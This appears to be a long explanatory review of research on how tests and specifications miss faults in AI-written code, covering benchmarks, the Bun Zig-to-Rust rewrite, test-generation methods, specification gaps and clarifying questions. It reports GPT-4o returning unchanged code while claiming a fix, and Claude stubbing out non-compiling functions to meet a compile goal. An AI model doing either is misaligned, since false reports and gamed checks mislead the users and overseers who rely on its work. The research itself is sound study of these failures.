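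### Passing the old tests without fixing the bug

Many projects run their existing tests on every proposed change. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what these tests reveal about AI-written changes. They took 212 small changes (187 bug fixes and 25 feature additions) from the histories of eight open-source C projects, including the video toolkit FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Three models each had one attempt at every change, given the affected file and the original description of the change. The researchers ran the project's tests where they could, and two researchers independently compared every result with the human version.

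GPT-4o did best of the three. Tests were available for 157 of the changes, and its versions passed for 124. The separate counts of passing changes and correct changes in each project limit how many could have been both:

| Project | Changes with a test suite | Passed | Passed and correct, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 | 56 | 10 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Five other projects | 84 | 51 | 42 |
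| Total | 157 | 124 | 55 |

So at least 69 of the 124 passing changes (56%) were wrong, and 60 of those were in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

The main reason is that developers often don't add a test when they fix a bug. The existing tests can catch changes that break working behaviour, but they passed while the bug was present, so they also pass if the model leaves it in place. In one task, GPT-4o had to stop a hash table from reading a missing key. It returned the functions unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed them. It submitted unchanged code like this for 15 of the 212 tasks.

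The 56% isn't an estimate for current agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, and none of the three could run the code, see the rest of the project or try again. The researchers' judgements may also contain errors. They judged ten of GPT-4o's changes to the parser generator Bison correct, but only five passed the tests and only four more had no test suite. At least one "correct" change must therefore have failed the tests or not compiled.

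One task had the opposite problem, where a test based on the human version would have rejected a working program that followed the description. The description asked for a function that returns 0 if its input isn't a JSON object, but the human version returns −1. All three models followed the description, though their code didn't compile for unrelated reasons.

### Security that nobody asked for

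People who request a feature seldom add that attackers must not be able to abuse it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents meet this unstated requirement. Its benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from open-source Python projects. For each feature, a developer had written a vulnerable version that the project later fixed. The agent receives the project with the feature removed, along with a request that describes only what the feature should do. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the original vulnerability.

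SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most tasks of any agent. It produced working features in 57.0% of tasks and features that were also secure in only 11.8%, so about four out of five working features were vulnerable.

Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human developer had already got wrong, so that rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary code. The benchmark tests whether agents avoid mistakes that people are known to make. The original developers would have scored zero, so it doesn't compare agents with a typical programmer.

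In one task, the agent had to write a password-checking function for the web framework Django. Some accounts have no usable password, and the agent's function returned "no" for these immediately. The answer was right, but it came measurably faster than the answer for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames were real. The secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Both versions pass a test that checks only the returned value.

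If silence in the request were the whole problem, stating the requirement would solve it. The evidence on this is mixed:

| Experiment | Correct and secure, before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on SusVibes, told the type of weakness | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told the weaknesses that the tests check | 56.1% | 68.6% |

The first row comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents had a general reminder about security even before the hint. With the hint, the share of working features fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%. The second row comes from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which concludes that the model can often write secure code when it knows the property is required. Almost a third of the model's programs were still wrong or insecure. The unstated requirement explains part of the gap, and the rest is ordinary failure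 to write correct, secure code.

Newer agents have improved faster at making features work than at making them secure. In April 2026, the best scores on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which extends SusVibes, were 84.9% for functionality and 24.0% for security, both from the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken the lead on both measures. The company sells security tools, so it has an interest in the subject. It has also made its scoring stricter. It excludes some tasks from the score as unfair but still runs them, because an agent that passes one may have remembered the project's real fix.

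*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. Giving agents more turns didn't help. The models almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy.

Such policies differ from other security requirements. No club wants visitors to run their own commands on its sign-up server, so that requirement is clear even if nobody writes it down. But each club decides for itself whether members may see one another's ages, so a test that fails the agent for guessing wrong may be too strict. The agent could still ask, or hide the ages until someone decides.

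*SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions to SusVibes tasks, the secure ones more often included planning, code and tests aimed at the relevant weakness. Getting agents to do this more often might improve security, but the pattern may also arise because some weaknesses are easier both to notice and to avoid.

### Rewriting a program against its old tests

In a rewrite, the old program shows what the new one should do, and its test suite is ready to use. One of the largest published examples is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025.

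The original version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Its tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million individual checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days the Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

Besides the tests, two more copies of Claude checked each file for differences between the Rust code and the Zig original, and Sumner read much of the two versions side by side. This review mattered most when the automated check was weak. At one stage, the goal was to make every part of the program compile, and Claude began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within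 hours.

By July, the developers knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. They had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes several:

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Some web pages stopped updating properly while a developer edited them | The translation put a necessary step inside a Rust debugging check, which the compiler leaves out of release versions |
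| Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes | The old code ignored the spare byte, while the new code treated it as a fatal error |
| Bun crashed on some large projects | Claude had left in a placeholder number, which cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
| A package name appeared with an extra "r" at the end | Code that adds colour to text also changed part of the name |

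The first fault didn't occur in debug versions, so a test run on one of those would have passed.

The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig version, which developers had tested with the same suite. More than a million checks therefore missed 128 old bugs and 19 new ones, and there may be others that nobody has found.

At least one old test was too strict. It gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message, because the old parser would run out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version needed less of this memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. The test's name suggests it was meant to prevent a crash, but it also required new versions to have the same limit as the old parser.

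Reports from use are favourable so far. When a program built the same small project 2,000 times, the Zig version's memory use grew to 6,745 MB, while the Rust version's levelled off at about 609 MB. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, found that the Zig version could stop answering database queries after a paused server woke up. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this failure and a memory leak "perfectly", and the company now runs it in production. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison, a software developer, inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased version of Bun inside, which confirms that the Rust version was in use but doesn't show how well it worked.

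Bun's rewrite is one success, so it can't show how often such rewrites succeed. Teams are less likely to publish an account of a rewrite they abandoned, and those who describe a successful one usually have a stake in it. A human team might also have introduced 19 regressions or more, but nobody has tried the same rewrite by hand. Bun had an unusually large test suite and an engineer who knew the code well, whereas the test suite for SpecBench's supervised C compiler contained no invalid programs.

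### Forty-four rewrites with a second set of tests

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to write 44 Python modules, most of which replace a popular library. Each module is a single file that uses only Python's standard library. All 44 pass their tests, which compare each module's outputs with those of the original library on the same inputs.

Ding and Stevens then tried test suites that people had written and that the models had not had access to during development. The results varied enormously:

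| Module | Held-out tests passed | Explanation for the failures |
|---|---|---|
| YAML, a format for structured data | 67 of 67 | None |
| dotenv, which reads settings files | 53 of 56 | Unusual cases |
| Markdown, a format for simple text documents | 80 of 110 | Ambiguous or extended syntax that the specification didn't settle |
| retry, which repeats failed operations | 7 of 36 | Different parameter names and ways of using the module |
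| filelock, which stops two programs from using a file at once | 0 of 13 | The same |

For 33 of the 40 modules in this comparison, the held-out tests also used names that the module didn't provide. A test that calls a function by the wrong name fails before it can check what the function does.

Ding and Stevens regard the naming differences as omissions from the specifications, not faults in the code. The filelock module met its own specification, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it fails to lock files. But the project also promises that its modules can replace the originals without other changes, and each module's specification left out that requirement. Anyone who relied on the promise would find that their program no longer ran.

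The Markdown module failed 30 of 110 tests (27%), but some of those failures may not be errors, because the format is ambiguous and the expected output may be only one acceptable reading of it. The score measures how closely the module matches what the human testers expected, which matters to someone replacing a library even where nobody would call the difference a bug.

Ding and Stevens conclude that a complete specification mattered more than a stronger model. The table fits this conclusion but covers only five modules. YAML also has a public standard and many existing parsers, so the models may have succeeded partly because their training data included similar code.

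They also found that reviews could make a module less compatible. When models reviewed code without a fixed specification, they suggested behaviour changes beyond the task. In trial runs, compatibility with outside tests fell by 5.5 percentage points after such reviews. When every comment had to refer to a clause in the specification or to code quality, models made about a fifth as many comments and compatibility no longer dropped.

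## How can gaps be found before the code is used?

Even a test suite as large as Bun's can miss many bugs, because a test finds a bug only if it triggers the bug and checks the result that the bug makes wrong. Several techniques, applied before the code is used, are good at finding behaviour that no test checks. Someone still has to read the specification to tell whether that behaviour is also underspecified.

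### Changing the program to test the tests

In mutation testing, a test that fails on a mutant, a slightly changed copy of the program, *kills* it. A mutant that survives may point to an unchecked case, but it can also survive for other reasons. Suppose the age check has tests at 10 and 40, and the sorting function has only its original test with Ana, Ben and Caro:

| Original code | Mutant | Tests | Meaning |
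|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` | `age < 18` | Both fail | The tests check this behaviour |
| `age >= 18` | `age > 18` | Both pass | Unchecked: the answers differ at 18, where the specification requires yes |
| `age >= 18` | `age > 17` | Both pass | Nothing: the answers are the same for every whole-number age |
| Program B | Program B without `reversed` | The test passes | Underspecified: only the order of ties changes |

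A test with age 18 would kill `age > 18`, but no test can kill `age > 17`, which is an *equivalent mutant*. No procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that they bias mutation testing results, although companies report that they aren't the main obstacle to using mutation testing. The change to program B does alter the output, but no requirement covers ties, so any test that kills that mutant is over-strict.

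Language models can now write both the mutants and the tests. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one agent strengthens the tests while another looks for mutants the tests don't catch. AdverTest outperformed search-based tools and earlier language-model methods on real defects.

### Checking properties and relations

In property-based testing of the sorting function, the properties are its two requirements, and a tool generates the lists. Program A fails on the first list that contains a repeated age, and how soon one appears depends on the generator. If it draws ages uniformly from 0 to 120, about 2.5% of three-person lists and 81% of twenty-person lists contain a repeat. Program B passes on every list because neither property covers ties.

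In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent chooses the properties to test in existing Python code, turns them into tests, and examines each failure. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test. Otherwise, it reports a bug. So the agent also decides, with some guidance from a rubric, what the code was supposed to do.

*Metamorphic testing* compares several runs of one program, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any run. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function that links several inputs and their outputs. The tester starts with one test and derives follow-up tests from it. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which first appeared as a technical report in 1998, proposes starting from tests that have already passed, because those tests may have missed errors.

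For the sorting function, a tester could shuffle the list and expect the same output. Given Ana, Ben, Dev, program B returns Ben, Dev, Ana. Given Dev, Ben, Ana, it returns Ben, Ana, Dev. Program B still meets the specification, which implies this relation only when all the ages differ. A relation that requires slightly more than the specification can expose an underspecified case, as long as the tester treats the failure as a possible gap in the specification rather than assuming it is a bug.

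Fuzzing needs no properties if it checks only for crashes and memory errors, as it did with lean-zip. A fuzzer might find that an empty age field crashes the sign-up form. A crash is clearly a fault, even if no requirement specifies what the form should do instead. But the same fuzzer would not detect program A losing Ana, because the program finishes normally.

### Comparing two programs

*Differential testing* uses a second program in place of an expected output. For the list of Ana, Ben and Dev, three sorting programs give three results:

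| Program | Output |
|---|---|
| Program A | Ben, Dev |
| Program B | Ben, Dev, Ana |
| Python's plain sort | Ben, Ana, Dev |

Program A's output differs from the others because of a bug, while Program B's differs from the plain sort's because the specification does not define the order of ties. The comparison shows only that the outputs differ, so a tester needs the specification to tell the two causes apart. If one of the programs is a reference implementation, testers count every difference as a fault in the other program, so even the reference's accidental choices become rules.

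Differential testing can't find a gap that both programs fill the same way, for example if both use Python's plain sort. If 95% of implementers settle an open question the same way, two programs chosen at random disagree about it only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and ten programs all agree about 60% of the time.

Ron and colleagues found that programs often share a mistake even when they are written with different tools or in different languages. If every program fills a gap in the same way, a tester has to work from the specification to find it, as Swamy and Lahiri do with small proof-oriented tests.

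### Tests written from the code they judge

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model turns a fault into an expected result when it writes tests for existing code. They used 145 changes that had already become part of three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas:

1. They mutated the changed code and kept only mutants that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect.
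2. They showed a language model the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines.
3. The model revised the test for up to six rounds, until it passed on the faulty code and covered those lines.
4. They ran the test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

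A poor result is almost inevitable with this method because tools of this kind accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and such a test can't reveal a fault in that code. The few tests that revealed faults still failed after six rounds, so existing tools would have discarded them. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

A test that asserts faulty behavior does more harm later, when it fails on the corrected code and makes the fix look like a mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through the projects' later changes, and 83–91% still asserted the faulty behavior at the end.

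### Tests written from the specification alone

An agent that writes tests without seeing the code can't copy the code's faults into them, but the tests may still be weak. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. The researchers had an average of 74 mutants per application, each designed to violate one requirement. They discarded any test that failed on the reference implementation, then counted how many mutants the remaining tests killed. In a separate task, the agents built the applications from the same specifications.

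| Model | Tests that were valid | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Agents often tested a feature but left out an important combination of inputs. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files at once, and one mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file. In other cases, the test's check on the output was too weak. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell, and Claude's test accepted the script because it was long and mentioned some commands, which was all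 the test checked.

Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it could also run the reference program. Its score rose more with additional reasoning, from 31.3% at a low setting to 46.5% at the highest one tested. The combined suites from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol killed 59% of the mutants, only slightly more than Claude's suites alone.

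A score of 55.5% can't be read as the share of ordinary bugs that the tests would catch, because Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the faults narrow. Of the mutants, 73% failed exactly one test in a reference suite that typically had hundreds. The reference suites kill every mutant because the researchers discarded any that survived them. A human team writing new tests from the same specifications might also miss many of the mutants.

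### A verifier in a fresh context

An agent that writes both a program and its tests may handle a subtle case correctly without thinking to test it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April examined whether a separate verifier would do better, using three small Python services with ten requirements each. They wrote the first service, for documents and payments, and had models from two other companies write the others, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment.

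The three services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each was a small edit to the reference implementation that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden suite. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. Verifiers started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests. Those that could read the program also received up to six mutants that their tests had failed to kill. The experiment ran five times on each service:

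| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own program | 85.1% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification and program | 93.7% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification first, then the program too | 95.4% |
| Verifier, GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then the program too | 85.1% |

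Sion and April registered two comparisons before the runs. The first compared the builder with the two-stage same-model verifier. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder, the builder detected one fault more often than the verifier, and they tied on the other 34. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. All of the verifier's advantage came from two services. On the equipment service, the builder and every same-model verifier found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

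The builder's own programs passed all the visible and hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the seeded faults were not its mistakes. They show whether its tests would catch a later change that broke the program. In the payment service, for example, a customer's device sends a key with each payment so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties the key to the user, and the builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, so someone who logged in again and retried could pay twice. Over five runs, the builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in the code that splits long lists into pages. The two-stage verifier caught them 6 out of 10 times.

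The second registered comparison was between two-stage verifiers from different providers. There were 13 faults that the same-model verifier detected more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none that GPT-5.5 detected more often. Using a different provider therefore didn't help here, but the experiment tested only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability. GPT-5.5 also used only a little over half as many tokens as the same-model verifier.

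Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents service. Same-model verifiers that began with only the specification raised two of them in most runs: whether "case-insensitive" covers letters outside the basic English alphabet, such as É and é, and whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder, the verifier that saw the program from the start, and GPT-5.5 never raised either point. No agent raised the question Sion and April use as their example, whether an administrator may read every document.

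Only 0.7–2.3% of the verifiers' tests wrongly rejected the reference implementation. Even a low rate can matter if a team releases only programs that pass every test. If 1% of tests are wrong, a suite of 60 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong test. This rate also excludes over-strict tests that the reference happens to pass. Two runs included tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters it couldn't encode. The specification leaves this open, but the reference accepts such passwords, so the tests looked valid even though they rejected correct programs.

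A defect in the researchers' test harness, the program that runs the tests, caused far more false failures. Some tests take arguments so they can run with several inputs, but the harness called them without any, so they failed on every program. These tests made up 282 of the 323 that Sion and April had first counted as invalid. In one run, the builder identified the problem when it rejected the verifier's complaints and left its program unchanged.

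With the defect, the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs from release. Correcting it reduced that number to 8 and left the detection results almost unchanged. The builder made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show how many faulty programs the verifier would have stopped.

### What a list of rules leaves out

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied what happens when testers don't know the less obvious rules. One task was to write a function that limits a number `x` to the range from `lo` to `hi`. A typical program returned `max(lo, min(x, hi))`. The researchers' list of rules also required an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`, but the request given to the programming model didn't mention this.

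Two models wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 of the programs broke a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from different information:

| What the tester worked from | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with instructions to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
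| The request, with random inputs and properties of its own choice | 28 |
| The request and the rules, written as a paragraph | 27 |
| The listed rules, with one test for each | 30 |
| The listed rules without those about invalid input | 6 |

When the researchers removed the rules about invalid input, the remaining tests were still accurate, but most of the faulty programs passed them. Haeri and Ghelichi see this as graceful, because the suite loses only the coverage of the missing rules. To a developer who has only the shorter list, however, the result looks like success, because every rule has a test, every test passes, and testing the listed rules can't reveal that one is missing.

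The programming models weren't given the rules either, so some of the 30 "faulty" programs were reasonable answers to the request. The experiment therefore partly compares testers that were given the rules with testers that had to guess them. Guessing also produced over-strict tests. Two of the 15 sets of properties that the tester chose itself rejected the Roman numeral IIII, although the rules allow it.

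The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the researchers ran the same tester model through a different service, it detected all 30 faulty programs without the rules. Across six tester models, the rules raised detection by 0 to 50 percentage points. On problems from HumanEval+, which already state their requirements clearly, tests written from the rules found 13 of 22 faulty programs, and tests written from the request found 14.

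The rules protected testers from copying the program's mistakes. For 24 of the faulty programs, tests based on the request found 7 of the faults when the tester couldn't see the program and none when it could. Tests based on the rules found all 24 either way.

Tests based on a wrong guess about the specification can still get a high mutation score. One function had to write a duration of exactly one hour as "1h". Testers who weren't given the rules expected "1h 0m 0s", so their tests rejected the correct program. Those tests killed all 18 mutants, while the tests based on the rules killed 14, because a test that rejects nearly everything also rejects mutants. *TestSuiteBench* avoids this problem by discarding invalid tests before counting killed mutants.

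Haeri and Ghelichi also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the rules from the request. Tests based on its rules found only 47% of the faulty programs, and none of those for the range function. When the researchers told it to concentrate on errors and extreme cases, the tests found all the faulty programs but also rejected 33% of the correct ones. One of its rules rejected lower-case Roman numerals, which the researchers' rules allow. The model could identify cases that needed a rule, but it still had to guess the rule.

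### Searching a standard for missing rules

Some tools look for missing rules in the specification itself. Dang, Tan and colleagues built one called SpecLens and used it on standards for 5G mobile networks (*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, 2026). These standards define the format of each message formally but describe in ordinary prose what a device should do when it receives one. The prose can't cover every combination of message and situation.

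The researchers treat each device as a *state machine*, which is always in one of a set of states and may change state when a message arrives. For a given state and message, they count the next states that the standard allows:

- **One:** the standard decides the behaviour.
- **None:** the standard has no rule, which they call a *gap*. The remedy is to write one.
- **Two or more:** the standard allows incompatible behaviours, which they call a *fork*. The remedy is to narrow the text or state the choice openly.

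SpecLens never builds a complete state machine for a standard. It works on one procedure at a time, such as setting up a connection:

1. It collects the text of the procedure and every clause that the text refers to.
2. A language model looks for open behaviour within single steps, then for open questions about order or about whether something must eventually happen.
3. The model classifies each finding as a gap or a fork and lists two to four behaviours that the text allows.
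4. The model describes those behaviours as a small state machine. An ordinary program then compares them and drops the finding if no later message could reveal a difference.
5. SpecLens designs a differential test for each remaining finding.

It repeats the search until two runs in a row yield at least 80% duplicates.

Dang and colleagues applied SpecLens to 36 procedures from six protocols. It produced 197 proposals with GPT-5.4-mini. For 40 of them, the researchers read the code of two independent implementations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, and confirmed that the two behaved differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the standards, and both accepted 145. In total, 185 proposals were supported, but the two kinds of support aren't equivalent. A difference between implementations can also come from a bug in one of them, whereas the experts judged whether the standard settles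 the question.

The researchers then ran differential tests on findings from all three language models in the study and confirmed 60 differences between the two implementations. In 32 cases, the implementations took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16, they ended up in different internal states, and in 12 they sent different notifications. For example, when a message describes two data flows with the same identifier, OpenAirInterface keeps the first description, srsRAN keeps the second, and both report success.

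Reading the standard can also reveal gaps that differential testing would miss because both implementations fill them the same way. But nobody knows how many gaps SpecLens overlooked. Only 5–17% of the gaps were found by all three models, depending on how strictly the researchers matched them, so relying on one model would leave many undiscovered.

Older standards have similar gaps. SpecLens also examined the standards for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A DNS server must raise a serial number when its records change, but the standard doesn't say by how much. After one update that made three changes, two servers raised the number by one and a third server raised it by three.

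More capable models still had trouble distinguishing an oversight from a deliberate choice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 searched the complete 5G standards without SpecLens's procedure. Of their 530 findings, only 244 were real cases of underspecification, and in 185 they mistook freedom the standard deliberately grants for a defect. One finding quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator. SpecLens makes fewer such mistakes, but it can't tell whether the standard's writers left a choice open on purpose, so a person has to decide whether to close it or document it.

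## Who settles the questions a specification leaves open?

Once a gap is found, someone has to decide what the program should do. The implementer can ask the person who ordered the program, apply a default rule, or make a choice and record it for approval. The person who ordered the program can also specify more in advance.

Each of these costs something. Suppose a question takes up time worth c, the implementer's guess would be wrong with probability p, and a wrong guess would cost L. Asking is worthwhile if

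pL > c

It is worth asking a question that costs €5 to avoid a 10% chance of a €2,000 mistake, but not to avoid a 50% chance of a badly worded debugging message that takes a few cents' worth of time to fix. An agent can weigh these costs only if it notices that the specification leaves a choice open; otherwise it acts as if there were no chance of a mistake.

### What asking achieves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured the value of asking on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request, questioned a model that played the client and knew all the requirements, and then built the software without further help. Two of the nine models also did the tasks without asking, and again with the full requirements:

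| Tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore recovered 62% of what Luna had lost through missing information and about half of what Flash had lost. The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

The agents could ask unlimited questions, but on average they stopped when the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the hidden requirements. They seldom misunderstood a full explanation, giving wrong answers in a separate quiz about only 2.8–6.4% of the fully explained requirements. Most of the remaining information loss therefore seems to come from questions they never asked.

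The timing of questions also mattered. Luna and Flash passed only 26% and 13% of the tasks when they could keep asking questions while writing the code. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Luna and Flash were the two cheapest models in the study, so stronger models may do better.

Asking questions before exploring doesn't work well either. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with missing or conflicting information. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The two experiments suggest that an agent should explore first, then ask, then build.

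Real clients are less helpful than simulated ones. In SWE-Clar, a model with the full requirements played the client, and a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it. At least about 300 of the 4,418 draft replies were wrong, and the checks corrected most of them. A real client has no such reviewer and may never have thought about the question.

The largest reported benefit comes from *ClarEval* (2026), in which Li, Wu and Chang made clear programming problems vague. GPT-4o passed 8.94% of the vague versions and 89.02% once it had the missing information. Some of the vague requests gave no goal at all, such as "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." Nobody could reliably guess what that function should do, so the 80-point difference reflects how much information the researchers removed, not how much a typical user leaves out.

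### How often agents ask without being told to

Both of those benchmarks instruct agents to ask about unclear requirements. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models without such an instruction on shortened descriptions of 500 real software issues, and the models went ahead without asking. When the prompt required them to question a simulated user, their results improved by up to 74%. With milder encouragement to ask, only two of the six models could distinguish vague descriptions from complete ones with notable accuracy: Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (89%).

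Newer models still missed most gaps in HiL-Bench, where agents had a tool for asking a person. On its software tasks, four models from early 2026 passed 67–85% of the time when they had all the information. When they had to use the tool to get missing information, they asked about only 24–36% of the gaps and passed 1–9% of the time. Each task had three to five gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time.

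Trinh and colleagues rejected any task that models could often pass by guessing, so the fall in pass rates overstates how much not asking hurts in ordinary work. They also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for relevant questions. It then asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

Telling an agent to ask more questions can produce many useless ones. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to filter them. For each possible question, a model writes three programs for each of two plausible answers, and all six run on the same inputs. The method keeps the question only if the two groups produce reliably different outputs. "Should people of equal age stay in sign-up order?" would pass this check, because the answer changes where Ana and Dev appear. Because the two groups must follow different answers,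 the method works even when the model would otherwise always fill the gap the same way.

On average across four models, CONTRA asked only 38% of the questions that the benchmark counted as important, though that was twice the 19% asked by agents that were simply told they could ask. Of the questions CONTRA asked, 45% were important by the benchmark's count, compared with 42% for the other agents.

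Anthropic found that in everyday use, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This finding doesn't show whether Claude Code asks about the important gaps in a specification.

### Default rules

An implementer can't ask about every case a specification leaves open, and once the program is running there may be no one to ask. A default rule decides these cases in advance.

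Suppose a club's program has a function that charges a member a given amount, and the specification covers only positive amounts. One day the function receives −20. The treasurer may be trying to return an overpayment of €20, or an attacker may have altered a web form. Four common defaults produce four different results:

| Default | What the function does with −20 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
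| Refuse unlisted cases | Returns an error and moves no money | The treasurer can't make a legitimate refund |
| Fail safely | Moves no money, holds the request and alerts a person | Nobody reads the alerts |
| Follow the surrounding code | Pays the member €20, because the club's invoices treat negative amounts as credits | An attacker can collect money |
| Copy the reference implementation | Charges €20, because the old program ignored minus signs | The club now owes the member €40 |

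All four functions meet the specification. For payments, the first two defaults are usually better, because a delayed refund is easier to put right than a stolen one. But refusing can be unsafe. If the payment system in a car park breaks down, keeping the barrier closed traps the drivers. Web servers also need a different default, because they must ignore unfamiliar TLS features.

Following the surrounding code takes little effort and keeps a program consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that agents already tend to do this. But agents can copy an old mistake as easily as a good convention. Copying a reference implementation protects users who depend on its current behaviour, including behaviour that nobody chose.

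The club can also replace the default with a written rule, such as "reject any amount that is not above zero", which settles zero and every negative amount.

### Writing more down

In *spec-driven development*, a written specification guides the agent's work from the start. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise the work around requirements written in ordinary language. Lahiri accepts that this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but objects that no tool can mechanically check code against informal prose.

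*Intent formalization*, Lahiri's alternative, turns a request into statements that a machine can check. The simplest is a single test, such as one that checks for the order Ben, Ana, Dev. A postcondition can require people of equal age to keep their original order in every list. The program can check this while running, or a verifier can prove it. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate the program from them. Researchers have used one such language to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats.

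A user doesn't have to write these statements. In TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, a model writes several programs and looks for tests on which they disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each proposed test. For the test that expects Ben, Ana, Dev, "yes" would settle the order of ties, while "undefined" would leave it open. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder misses any gap that all its candidate programs fill the same way.

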